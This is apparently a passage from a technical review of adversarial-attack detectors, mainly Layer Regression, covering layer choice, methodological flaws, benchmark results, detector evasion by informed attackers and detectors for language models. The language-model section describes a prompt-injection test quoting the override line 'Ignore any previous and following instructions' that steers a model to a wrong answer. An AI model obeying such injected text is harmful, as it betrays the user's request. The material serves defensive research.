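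Mumcu and Yilmaz do not report the widths of the two hidden layers or the length of training, so anyone who wants to reproduce the detector has to consult their public code. By a rough estimate, the regressor adds little computation. If both hidden layers had 1,000 units, it would have 8,330 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 2,048 weights, or about 11.4 million. ResNet-50 has only about twice as many weights, but it performs roughly four billion multiplications per image because it reuses each filter at many positions. The regressor uses each weight once, so it would add less than 0.3% to that number.

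For ImageNet, Mumcu and Yilmaz trained the regressor on 40,000 validation images, which the classifier had not been trained on, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they trained the regressor on the 50,000 training images. Classifiers are normally trained on those images too, and often fit them more closely than new ones, so the relation between layers that the regressor learned may be slightly off for test images. In both cases, they used Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Their speech detector is smaller still and uses a slice of a single layer and 2,000 training clips.

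### Which layers to use as input

The condition derived earlier for a guaranteed increase in the error, D > 2e + δ, makes the choice of layers a trade-off. The choice of input layers does not affect D, the distance that the attack moves the deep features. Inputs from deeper layers make prediction easier and so reduce the clean error e. But the attack has changed those layers more, which increases δ, the shift in the prediction. With made-up numbers and D = 10:

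| Input layers | Clean error e | Prediction shift δ | 2e + δ | Increase guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 5 | 1 | 11 | No |
| Intermediate | 3 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Very late | 1 | 9 | 11 | No |

When the regressor's inputs come from very late layers, it predicts well on both clean and attacked images, so the residual barely differs between them. This explains an apparent conflict with the layer-wise autoencoders, which separated most attacks best in the last layers. A layer where an attack shows clearly is useful to a detector that examines only that layer, and is a good target for a regressor, but it is a poor input.

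Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the trade-off on DeiT, a vision transformer, with CIFAR-100. They trained four regressors on different attention layers and measured the AUROC against PGD and PIF, an attack that changes whole patches of pixels at a time.

| Input layers | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8, 13 and 17 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

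The last layer gives results barely better than guessing, as the theory predicts. Layers 5 to 7 are clearly the best of the four choices. The comparison with layers 8, 13 and 17 is the most informative, because both regressors use three layers. The regressors in the first and last rows use only one layer each, so with equal slices they had a third as many inputs, and depth may not explain all of the difference.

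Layers near the centre of the network also located image defects most accurately in *FRE* (2022), which detects them by compressing and rebuilding a layer's features. *FRE* attributes this to the way these layers combine spatial detail with meaning. That has little to do with how far an attack has progressed, so the result does not support the trade-off described here.

### Doubts about how the layers were chosen

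Mumcu and Yilmaz recommend, as a general rule, choosing three layers at random from between one fifth and four fifths of the way through the network, but the layers in their experiments do not consistently follow this rule.

| Network | Layers counted | Range under the rule | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 3–12 | 5, 8, 13 |
| InceptionV3 | 94 | 19–75 | 15, 25, 35 |
| VGG19 | 37 | 8–29 | 8, 13, 17 |
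| ViT | 23 | 5–18 | 8, 13, 17 |
| DeiT | 24 | 5–19 | 8, 13, 17 (ImageNet); 5, 6, 7 (CIFAR-100) |
| LeViT | 12 | 3–9 | 3, 5, 7 (ImageNet); 5, 6, 7 (CIFAR-100) |

ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 each have a selected layer outside the range. Three networks of different depths share the combination 8, 13 and 17, which separate random draws would almost never produce. For DeiT and LeViT, the choice also depends on the dataset. Mumcu and Yilmaz say they tried several options and report the layers that gave the best results, so the published scores reflect the detector's performance with selected layers, not with the random rule.

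The original DeiT models have 12 blocks with one attention projection each, yet the paper counts 24 such layers in one place and 25 in another. Mumcu and Yilmaz selected layers by name, and in the software library they used, the projection's name is also part of the name of the dropout step that follows it. If their search matched both, it would have found 24 layers. Layers 5 to 7 would then belong to the third and fourth blocks, and two of the three would contain identical values because dropout does nothing at test time.

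A more serious problem is that the DeiT comparison used attacks that also appear in the main results. The earlier version of the paper gives those results to three decimals, and the scores for DeiT on CIFAR-100 are 0.867 for PGD and 0.972 for PIF, the same as in the layer comparison. The same results were thus used to choose the layers and to evaluate the detector, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. The chosen layers still achieved AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.957 against the five attacks that the published comparison leaves out, so the choice is not specific to PGD and PIF. But those five attacks also use the network's gradients, and the test images are the same.

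The choice of layers probably has a modest effect on the overall average. Using layers 8, 13 and 17 would have lowered the two DeiT scores by 0.17 on average. If all seven DeiT scores on CIFAR-100 had fallen by that much, the average over all six networks would have dropped from 0.97 to about 0.94. But for someone protecting one particular network, the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 is large.

Clean data is enough to train the regressor, but choosing its input layers also requires some attacked images, because the layers that give the lowest error on clean data are the late ones, which detect attacks worst. A fair test would choose the layers with one set of attacks and images and measure the AUROC with another.

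The description of the slices is also inconsistent. In the main text, Mumcu and Yilmaz report good results from "slicing the middle 60% portion of each selected layer". For ResNet-50, that would give about 120,000 inputs instead of 8,330, and most of the listed slices start at the first entry, not in the middle. The 60% may refer to the rule for choosing layers, since the stretch from one fifth to four fifths of the way through a network is its middle 60%. For DeiT, the listed slice contains the first 200 numbers of the first four tokens. These tokens are normally the classification token and three patches from the top left corner, although attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the image.

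To hinder informed attackers, Mumcu and Yilmaz also suggest joining the slices in a random order at test time. Three slices allow only six orders. A perceptron has separate weights for each input position, so one trained on a single order would predict badly on the other five, even for clean images. The regressor would have to be trained on all six orders, or the detector would need a separate regressor for each. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not say which solution they used.

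### Alternatives for the regressor and the score

The simplest alternative to a perceptron is a linear regressor, f(v) = Wv + b. (The pseudocode in the 2024 version is titled "Linear Regression", but the model it describes is the perceptron.) A similar linear map, the tuned lens, predicts a language model's final output from its intermediate layers. A linear regressor has a higher error on clean inputs if the true relation is nonlinear, but its stability is easier to control. If an attack changes the regressor's input by Δv, the prediction shifts by WΔv, whose length is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of Δv.

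A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, makes the regressor more stable in the directions where it matters most. If the inputs are uncorrelated and input i has variance sᵢ² on clean data, the penalty multiplies its weight by

sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, an input that normally varies by 10 keeps 99.99% of its weight, while one that normally varies by 0.01 keeps only 1%. An attack that pushes the second input far outside its usual range therefore has little effect on the prediction. This addresses the earlier concern about directions in which clean data barely varies. A penalty on a perceptron's weights should help similarly, but the effect is harder to calculate.

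A linear regressor can be larger than a perceptron. For ResNet-50, W would have 8,330 × 2,048 entries, or about 17 million, more than the perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. With so many weights, it would also fit some of the noise in its training data. Each predicted feature has 8,331 weights, including the constant. If the true relation is linear with Gaussian inputs and noise, and we fit it to 40,000 images without a penalty, the expected squared error is about 0.79 times the noise variance on the training images and 1.26 times on new ones. New clean images would score about 60% higher than training images, so a threshold taken from the training errors would flag far too many of the new ones.

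The best capacity for the perceptron is not known. A lower prediction error on clean inputs does not necessarily mean better detection, so the capacity can only be chosen by comparing detection results. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not test different sizes or a linear regressor.

The score could also take into account that some features are harder to predict than others. Let r be the prediction residual and Σ the covariance matrix of residuals on clean images, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. The scaled score is

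S_Σ(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

MaRS, a detector that projects features onto a learned basis, scales its residuals in this way. Suppose the residuals of two features are uncorrelated and typically measure 2 and 0.1. An attacked image has residuals of 2 and 1, so the second is ten times its usual size. The plain sum of squares is 5, compared with an average of 4.01 for clean images, so the attack hardly stands out. The scaled score is 1 + 100 = 101, compared with an average of 2 for clean images.

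Scaling requires estimating Σ, which has about 2.1 million different entries when there are 2,048 features. Dividing by its smallest variances magnifies any errors in estimating them, so engineers usually add a small constant to every variance first. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also produce a large score if it affects a feature that the regressor normally predicts almost perfectly. The unscaled error used in Layer Regression is less sensitive to such changes, but it also overlooks attacks that affect only the most predictable features.

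## Experiments on adversarial images, video and speech

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested Layer Regression on six image classifiers: three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) and three vision transformers (ViT, DeiT and LeViT). They attacked each classifier in seven ways on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, for a total of 84 combinations. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

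All seven attacks use the network's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and APGD adjusts PGD's step size as it runs. The other four (VMI, VNI, PIF and ANDA) also take repeated gradient steps, but are designed to produce images that fool other networks too. The attacks are therefore less varied than a reader might expect from 84 combinations.

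In each combination, the normal inputs were clean images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the anomalous inputs were attacked images that it labelled wrongly. Out of 10,000 ImageNet test images, ViT labelled 8,457 correctly, ResNet50 7,701 and VGG19 only 4,257 (43%). A standard VGG19 labels more than 70% of such images correctly, so the set-up probably had a fault, perhaps in how the images were scaled.

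### Results by classifier

The table gives Layer Regression's average AUROC over the seven attacks, and its lowest score against any one of them.

| Network | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, lowest | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
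| DeiT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| LeViT | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Mumcu and Yilmaz report overall averages of 0.99 for ImageNet and 0.97 for CIFAR-100, although their 42 individual ImageNet scores average 0.98. The lowest scores are 0.85 for ViT against ANDA and 0.87 for DeiT against PGD, both on CIFAR-100. The same two networks gave the best results on ImageNet, so transformers are not harder to protect in general. All of these scores come from layers that Mumcu and Yilmaz picked for their good results.

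ANDA gave the lowest or joint lowest score for every network on ImageNet. It is designed to fool other networks too, so it may partly fool the regressor, which would keep the residual small. This cannot be the whole explanation, because VMI is designed to do the same, and Layer Regression detects it on ImageNet with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

An engineer cannot work out from AUROC alone how many attacks a usable threshold would catch, but can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width.

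| AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 58% |
| 0.97 | 84% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 3% |

The percentages are only a guide, because real scores may not follow this pattern. But they show that the difference between 0.99 and 0.85 is much larger in practice than it looks, and that even 0.99 may be too low for a system that handles millions of harmless images.

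### The competing detectors

Mumcu and Yilmaz compared Layer Regression with six other methods that need little computation. The best two of the six, JPEG compression and random resizing, average 0.64 over both datasets. Layer Regression scores much higher, but the comparison favors it more than it first appears.

Five of the six are methods for cleaning images, not for detecting attacks. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear with it. To turn these methods into detectors, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared the classifier's answer before and after cleaning, and counted any change of class as an alarm. Such a detector has only two possible scores, so its AUROC depends on just two rates:

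AUROC = ½ + (detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2.

An AUROC of 0.64 thus means that the rate of changed answers was 28 percentage points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A finer score, such as how far the class probabilities moved, might have done better. In some cases, cleaning changed the answer more often on clean images than on attacked ones. For VGG19 on ImageNet, JPEG compression scored 0.33 against PIF, a difference of 34 percentage points.

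The sixth method, feature squeezing, was designed as a detector. It reduces the image's colour depth and smooths it, then measures how much the network's prediction changes. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.01 or 0.02 against six of the seven attacks, which means that it almost always ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The likely reason is that a strong attack makes the network so sure of the wrong class that squeezing hardly changes its prediction, while predictions for clean images are less stable. This high confidence in the wrong class also makes softmax confidence fail as a detector.

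Reversing feature squeezing's score would raise a result of 0.01 to 0.99, but the right direction differs between networks. On ImageNet, the method reached between 0.82 and 0.93 for ViT without reversal. Choosing the better direction separately for each network and dataset raises its average from about 0.43 to 0.76. This is the best average of the six methods that need little compute, but still far below Layer Regression's. Choosing the direction requires some attacked images, as did choosing Layer Regression's layers.

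*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) found a similar split in an independent test of feature squeezing on six ImageNet classes. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. With changes of up to 8/255, feature squeezing scored 87 to 99 on a vision transformer. On VGG-16 it scored 92 against the single-step attack FGSM, but only 13 against Carlini-Wagner and 10 against AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. If half the images were attacked, flagging every image would score about 67, so the search for the best threshold failed to find even that simple option for those two attacks.

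The largest gap in the comparison is that it leaves out low-compute detectors that use the network's own features, such as Mahalanobis distance and deep k-nearest neighbours. Under PGD on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Layer Regression scored 0.98, while Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect in tests by Lorenz and colleagues. The attack settings may differ, and Mahalanobis distance failed against DeepFool, an attack on which Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test their detector. Still, a detector that needs little compute can score higher than 0.64 against PGD.

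The 2024 version also had a stronger runner-up. Mumcu and Yilmaz report 672 combinations of attack, dataset, network and defence in that version, with an average of 97.6% for Layer Regression and 82.9% for the next best method. Since 672 is 84 times 8, the comparison included eight defences, one more than the published table. The extra defence was probably VLAD, which appears in the published version only in a smaller test.

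In that smaller test, Mumcu and Yilmaz used 1,000 ImageNet images, three classifiers and the same seven attacks. VLAD checks the classifier's answer against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce many disturbed copies of the input, then averages a score over them.

| Detector | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ViT | Reported average | Seconds per image |
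|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAD | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.1431 |
| EPS-AD | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.9998 |
| Layer Regression | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

EPS-AD and Layer Regression are practically tied. VLAD was at a disadvantage because Mumcu and Yilmaz designed it to average over the 30 frames of a video, and here it had only one image.

### Speed

The strongest argument for Layer Regression over EPS-AD is its speed, but one of the published numbers is wrong. Mumcu and Yilmaz write that their detector is 1.3 million times faster than EPS-AD. They measured 2.9998 seconds per image for EPS-AD and 0.0004 for Layer Regression, a ratio of about 7,500. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a speed-up of 1.3 million would require Layer Regression to take about 2.3 microseconds per image.

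The conclusion still holds after the correction. Three seconds per image on a powerful graphics card is too slow for most real-time uses, while 0.4 milliseconds is negligible. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not say whether their timing includes the classifier's own run. Leaving it out would be reasonable for Layer Regression, since the classifier has to process the image anyway. The cleaning methods need a second run of the classifier on the cleaned image, which adds to their detection time.

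### Images outside the test

The tests contain no clean images that the classifier mislabels. Mislabeled images tend to be unusual or ambiguous, and the regressor may also predict their features badly. ResNet50 mislabels 23% of the clean ImageNet images. If a threshold flagged 5% of the clean images that ResNet50 labels correctly and 20% of those it mislabels, the overall false alarm rate would be about 8.5% instead of 5%.

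Leaving out failed attacks is easier to justify, because they do no direct harm. An operator might still want to know about them, since they are a sign that someone is trying to fool the network. They are probably also harder to detect, because an attack that does not change the network's output has usually moved the deep features less.

More importantly, Mumcu and Yilmaz did not measure false alarms on clean images that had been changed harmlessly, such as by compression, blurring or resizing. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a serious problem with compression for a related kind of detector, which uses a distance-based score computed on the features of a deepfake detector. In separating attacked images from images saved as JPEG files at quality 60, this score had an AUROC of 0.022, meaning that it almost always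 rated the compressed images as more suspicious than the attacked ones. At quality 80, the AUROC was 0.182. Combining Mahalanobis distances from five layers removed the problem in a pilot with 100 images per category, but the training examples for the combination included compressed images.

Images of an unfamiliar kind of subject can also cause false alarms. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) used ImageNet photographs to set the thresholds of several detectors, aiming for 0.5% false alarms, and then tested the detectors on satellite images. GeoLID, which examines how feature vectors lie among their neighbours at several layers, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. Resetting its threshold on satellite images reduced that to 0.2%, but the share of attacks GeoLID caught fell from 84% to 29%. A detector based on prediction residuals could have the same problem, because the regressor's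 error grows on any input unlike its training data.

### Weaker, stronger and different attacks

Mumcu and Yilmaz varied the strength of a PGD attack on ViT from 4/255 to 128/255, where the disturbance is plainly visible. Layer Regression performed equally well at every strength, while EPS-AD did considerably worse at 4/255. They did not test attacks weaker than 4/255, which can still succeed. Wan and Yang, for example, attack CLIP with changes of at most 3/255.

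The experiments also covered attacks with a different aim or limit. Targeted attacks push the network towards a particular wrong class, and Layer Regression detected them with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on ResNet50 and ViT. Attacks that limit the total length of the change, instead of the change to each pixel, were slightly harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.96. Against AutoAttack, the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 for InceptionV3 to 0.99 for VGG19, ViT and DeiT.

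These tests all use attacks that optimize an image directly. According to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, detectors that do well against gradient-based attacks miss newer attacks that use generative models, whose perturbations have a different, less even pattern. Layer Regression does not look for a particular pattern, which might help, but Mumcu and Yilmaz report no test on such attacks.

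### Video, speech and traffic signs

For video, Mumcu and Yilmaz used networks that recognize human actions in clips from the Kinetics-400 dataset. They attacked these networks with PGD-v, which adapts PGD to video, and Flick, which makes a clip's colours flicker. They compared Layer Regression with VLAD and two methods specific to video, AdvIT and Shuffle. AdvIT checks frames against artificial ones built from the motion in the clip, and Shuffle reorders the frames.

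| Detector | MViT, PGD-v | MViT, Flick | X3D, PGD-v | X3D, Flick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Shuffle | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| VLAD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Layer Regression | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The detector's advantage over VLAD is small and is based on four comparisons, and VLAD does better in one of them. There is also some doubt about the second network, because the results are for X3D but the supplement lists the detector's layers for a different network, CSN.

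In speech recognition, Layer Regression reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 500 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, using the Wav2vec network. This evidence is thin because the experiment included no competing detector and only one attack, the single-step FGSM, which the study with layer-wise autoencoders had already found easy to detect in early layers.

The traffic sign test is more interesting because two of its four attacks do not make small changes across the whole image. One places a patch on the sign, and the other imitates the effect of natural light falling on it. With a ResNet50 and German road signs in 43 classes, the results were:

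| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.97 |
| PGD | 0.99 |
| Patch | 0.95 |
| Light | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.96 |

A visible patch substantially changes the early features wherever it appears, so the theory's assumption that they stay close to their clean values no longer holds. Detection still worked, though slightly less well. Either the deep features changed even more, or the regressor made large errors because it had never seen such early features. In the second case, Layer Regression might also flag unfamiliar natural inputs, but this experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

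### Later detectors and the lack of an independent test

Three later projects could have provided an independent check on these results, but none of them reran Layer Regression.

Mizrahi and colleagues published their detector, U-CAN, a few months before the final version of Layer Regression and did not compare the two. U-CAN attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers of a frozen classifier (16 in a ResNet-50, for example). Each auxiliary network compresses its layer's output to a low-dimensional vector with norm 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Training on clean, labelled images pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. An attacked image should then land away from the clusters, or near different clusters at different layers.

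U-CAN only produces these cleaner features, and another detector must score them. Mizrahi and colleagues combined it with deep k-nearest neighbours and with deep neural rejection, which trains extra classifiers at intermediate layers and rejects an image if their outputs are inconsistent. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three datasets and three networks, with image changes of up to 8/255.

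| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| The same with U-CAN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Deep neural rejection | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| The same with U-CAN | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

The scores are not directly comparable with AUROC, and they are somewhat inflated because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test after the fact. Their way of selecting layers would still be useful for Layer Regression. They chose layers by how well clean validation images clustered by class, which required no attacked images. U-CAN's main drawback is its training, which took up to 1,500 passes through the data.

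*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, comes closer to the idea behind Layer Regression. It adapts Uninformed Students, the method from industrial inspection. Ten small student networks learn on clean images to predict a teacher's features from small image patches. The teacher is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the classifier under attack. The score is the sum of the students' average prediction error and their disagreement with one another, after both are put on a common scale.

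Rojas measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false alarm rate of 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is 10% for pure guessing. The next table shows this rate for PGD attacks with changes of up to 8/255. LID, one of the competing detection methods, estimates how many dimensions the data has around a given input.

| Dataset | Student-teacher | Mahalanobis distance | LID |
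|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92% | 78% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44% | 84% | 35% |
| ImageNet | 12% | 77% | 27% |

The student-teacher detector is excellent on simple images and almost useless on ImageNet. Its detection rate there rose only against much stronger attacks, reaching 34% at 32/255 and 89% at 64/255. The two competing detectors had an advantage because they learned from attacked images how to combine evidence from several layers. Rojas, who had little computing time to tune the students, suggests that they were too small to learn how a network turns such varied images into features.

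Layer Regression's AUROC of 0.98 under PGD with a ResNet50 on ImageNet contrasts sharply with this result, although the two methods are similar. The trade-off between input layers may explain the difference. Raw pixels are the earliest possible input, so the prediction error on clean images is large and an attack adds little to it. In the DeiT experiment, too, the first layer was a poorer input than layers 5 to 7. However, the classifiers and students also differ in size, so only a direct comparison could show whether this explanation is right.

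Wan and Yang cite Layer Regression but do not name it among the detectors they ran. They ran two controls of their own that use feature residuals, and these caught 5% to 41% of attacks. The main text does not define the residuals, so these results cannot substitute for a test of Layer Regression.

The VoteAlign detector protects CLIP and is designed to raise very few false alarms. It averages the scores that three small models compute from CLIP's internal features. If the average exceeds a threshold, a separate linear classifier checks the same features, and VoteAlign raises an alarm only if this classifier also flags the image. Unlike Layer Regression, VoteAlign is trained on attacked images, using 8,000 pairs of clean images and their PGD versions.

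Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold on 50,000 clean images, with a target of 0.1% false alarms, and tested it on another 100,000. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms. The best competitor, which measures how the model's response changes when the image is padded, caught 95.56% and raised 89. Feature squeezing caught 21%. VoteAlign also caught at least 99.48% of attacks in the four other settings, including AutoAttack. VoteAlign added 2.62 milliseconds per image on an older graphics card than the one Mumcu and Yilmaz used.

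Nobody has published comparable numbers for Layer Regression at such strict thresholds. By the rough conversion given earlier, an AUROC of 0.99 would correspond to catching 58% of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Every result reported here for Layer Regression comes from its developers, Mumcu and Yilmaz, who also developed the newer detector based on noise amplification.

### Attackers who know about the detector

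All the scores so far are for attackers who ignore the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested Layer Regression on ViT against an informed attacker, who tries to fool the classifier while keeping the prediction error low. The AUROC fell from 0.99 to between 0.78 and 0.81, depending on how much the attacker could change the image. At an AUROC of about 0.80, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch roughly a third of the attacks.

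Even 0.80 may be too optimistic. Any change possible within a limit of 4/255 is also possible within 128/255, so a well-designed attack should do at least as well with the larger limit. But the AUROC was 0.81 at both, which suggests that the attack did not find the best changes. Mumcu and Yilmaz also report only one attack setting and one network, whereas a real attacker could try many settings and keep the most successful.

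It is also unclear how their proposed protection, joining the slices in a random order at test time, affected the result. They apparently used it in this experiment but report no result without it. They also don't explain how the perceptron can still work after the reordering. The pseudocode joins the slices the same way in training and testing, with no shuffling step, so any explanation would have to be in the public code. If the perceptron learned only one order, the protection could have made the detector worse and caused part of the drop to 0.80.

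Other detectors have similar trouble with informed attackers. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), the attacker used each detector's own score to attack it, on three sets of small images. Detectors based on confidence or on features missed far more attacks than a new detector trained against such attacks.

Rojas tested informed attackers more thoroughly than Mumcu and Yilmaz did, trying twelve settings of the attack and reporting the most successful. An attack counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier and escaped a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate. On handwritten digits, the attack failed against every detector. On house numbers, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student-teacher detector and almost always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded very often against all the detectors.

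Rojas's explanation for the house numbers supports the case for predicting features instead of only describing them. Mahalanobis distance and LID use only the features, so an attacker can evade them by altering the image until its features look normal. To evade the student-teacher detector, the attacker must also make the features match what the students predict for that image. On the harder datasets, even tiny changes fool the classifier, and the students' predictions were too inaccurate for this extra requirement to stop the attacker.

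## Tests on language models

Several detectors for language models use the relations between layers. Few predict deep features from early ones, even though the design of these models makes this look easy, at least between neighbouring layers.

### How a transformer carries its features forward

A language model represents each token of a text by a vector, often of a few thousand numbers. Because of the skip connections, every layer adds an update to this vector instead of replacing it:

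hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

The update to a token's vector also depends on the vectors of other tokens, through attention. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, but the name is unrelated to prediction residuals.

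Each layer's update is usually small compared with the vector it is added to, so copying hₗ already predicts hₗ₊₁ well. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map between neighbouring layers of models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT. The map captured about 99% of the variance in the next layer. The share fell considerably when they fitted only the update, hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.

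The 99% is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work. A linear map can copy hₗ exactly, so all of its error comes from predicting the update the layer computes. If the update makes up 2% of the variance and the map misses 1%, it misses half of the update's variance. Subtracting hₗ changes the percentage of variance explained but not the prediction residual, because hₗ is removed from both the actual vector and the predicted one.

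Ordinary text can also produce large prediction errors. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, most of the linear map's errors were small but a few were very large. A detector that flags large errors would need a high threshold to accept such text, and would then miss anomalies with moderate errors.

### The tuned lens and manipulated prompts

Applying the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. This method, the logit lens, fails on some models because the layers encode features differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for the difference with an affine map, a matrix Aₗ and a constant bₗ, for each layer:

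qₗ = softmax(LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) · W).

LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step and W is its unembedding. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ to bring qₗ close to the model's final prediction p. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(v) log(p(v)/qₗ(v)) over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two predictions are identical.

A language model's predictions at successive layers form a path that usually approaches the final answer smoothly. Belrose and colleagues expected unusual inputs to produce unusual paths, and tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added message that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions" and told the model to print a wrong answer.

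For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer and joined them into one vector. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to vectors from normal prompts only. The table shows AUROCs for local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. The other detector, isolation forest, did slightly worse on average with the tuned lens (0.85 against 0.87) but clearly better with the logit lens (0.79 against 0.70). The last column shows AUROCs for a variant of Mahalanobis distance calculated from the middle layer's features.

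| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 61% → 7% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 73% → 32% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
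| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens and the distance score are both perfect on five tasks, although the distance score uses only one layer and needs no lens. Over all nine tasks, the distance score averages 0.89 and the tuned lens 0.87. The test was also easy in one respect, because every injected prompt contained nearly the same extra message and no normal prompt contained any. A detector could therefore do well by detecting the added text, whether or not that text changed the model's answer.

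The pattern has held on much larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each lens matrix was the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, which requires fewer parameters than a full matrix. On the five easy tasks, their detector had an average AUROC of 0.997 at every model size. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, although the logit lens did worse, with 0.68 and 0.56.

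*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses a related method to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The method follows the prompt from token to token instead of layer to layer. It measures the entropy of an intermediate layer's prediction at each token and turns the sequence of entropies into a score. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens.

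Belrose and colleagues also found that in Pythia 12B, two dimensions of the running vector vary so much from the fourth layer onwards that they dominate the covariance. This is a practical obstacle to regressing one layer on another, because a plain squared error, like the one in Layer Regression, would mostly measure how well the regressor predicts those two dimensions. Scaling each residual by its normal spread would avoid this.

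### BLOOD: how sharply a layer responds

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed BLOOD, a detector that needs no model of normal data. They reasoned that training smooths the transformations between layers for familiar inputs, so that a slight change in one layer's features changes the next layer's only slightly. For unfamiliar inputs, the transformations should stay less smooth.

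The Jacobian Jₗ of a step is the table of its slopes. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast feature i of the next layer changes when feature j of the current layer changes. BLOOD adds up the squares of all the entries:

φₗ(x) = ‖Jₗ(hₗ)‖² = Σᵢⱼ (∂hₗ₊₁,ᵢ / ∂hₗ,ⱼ)².

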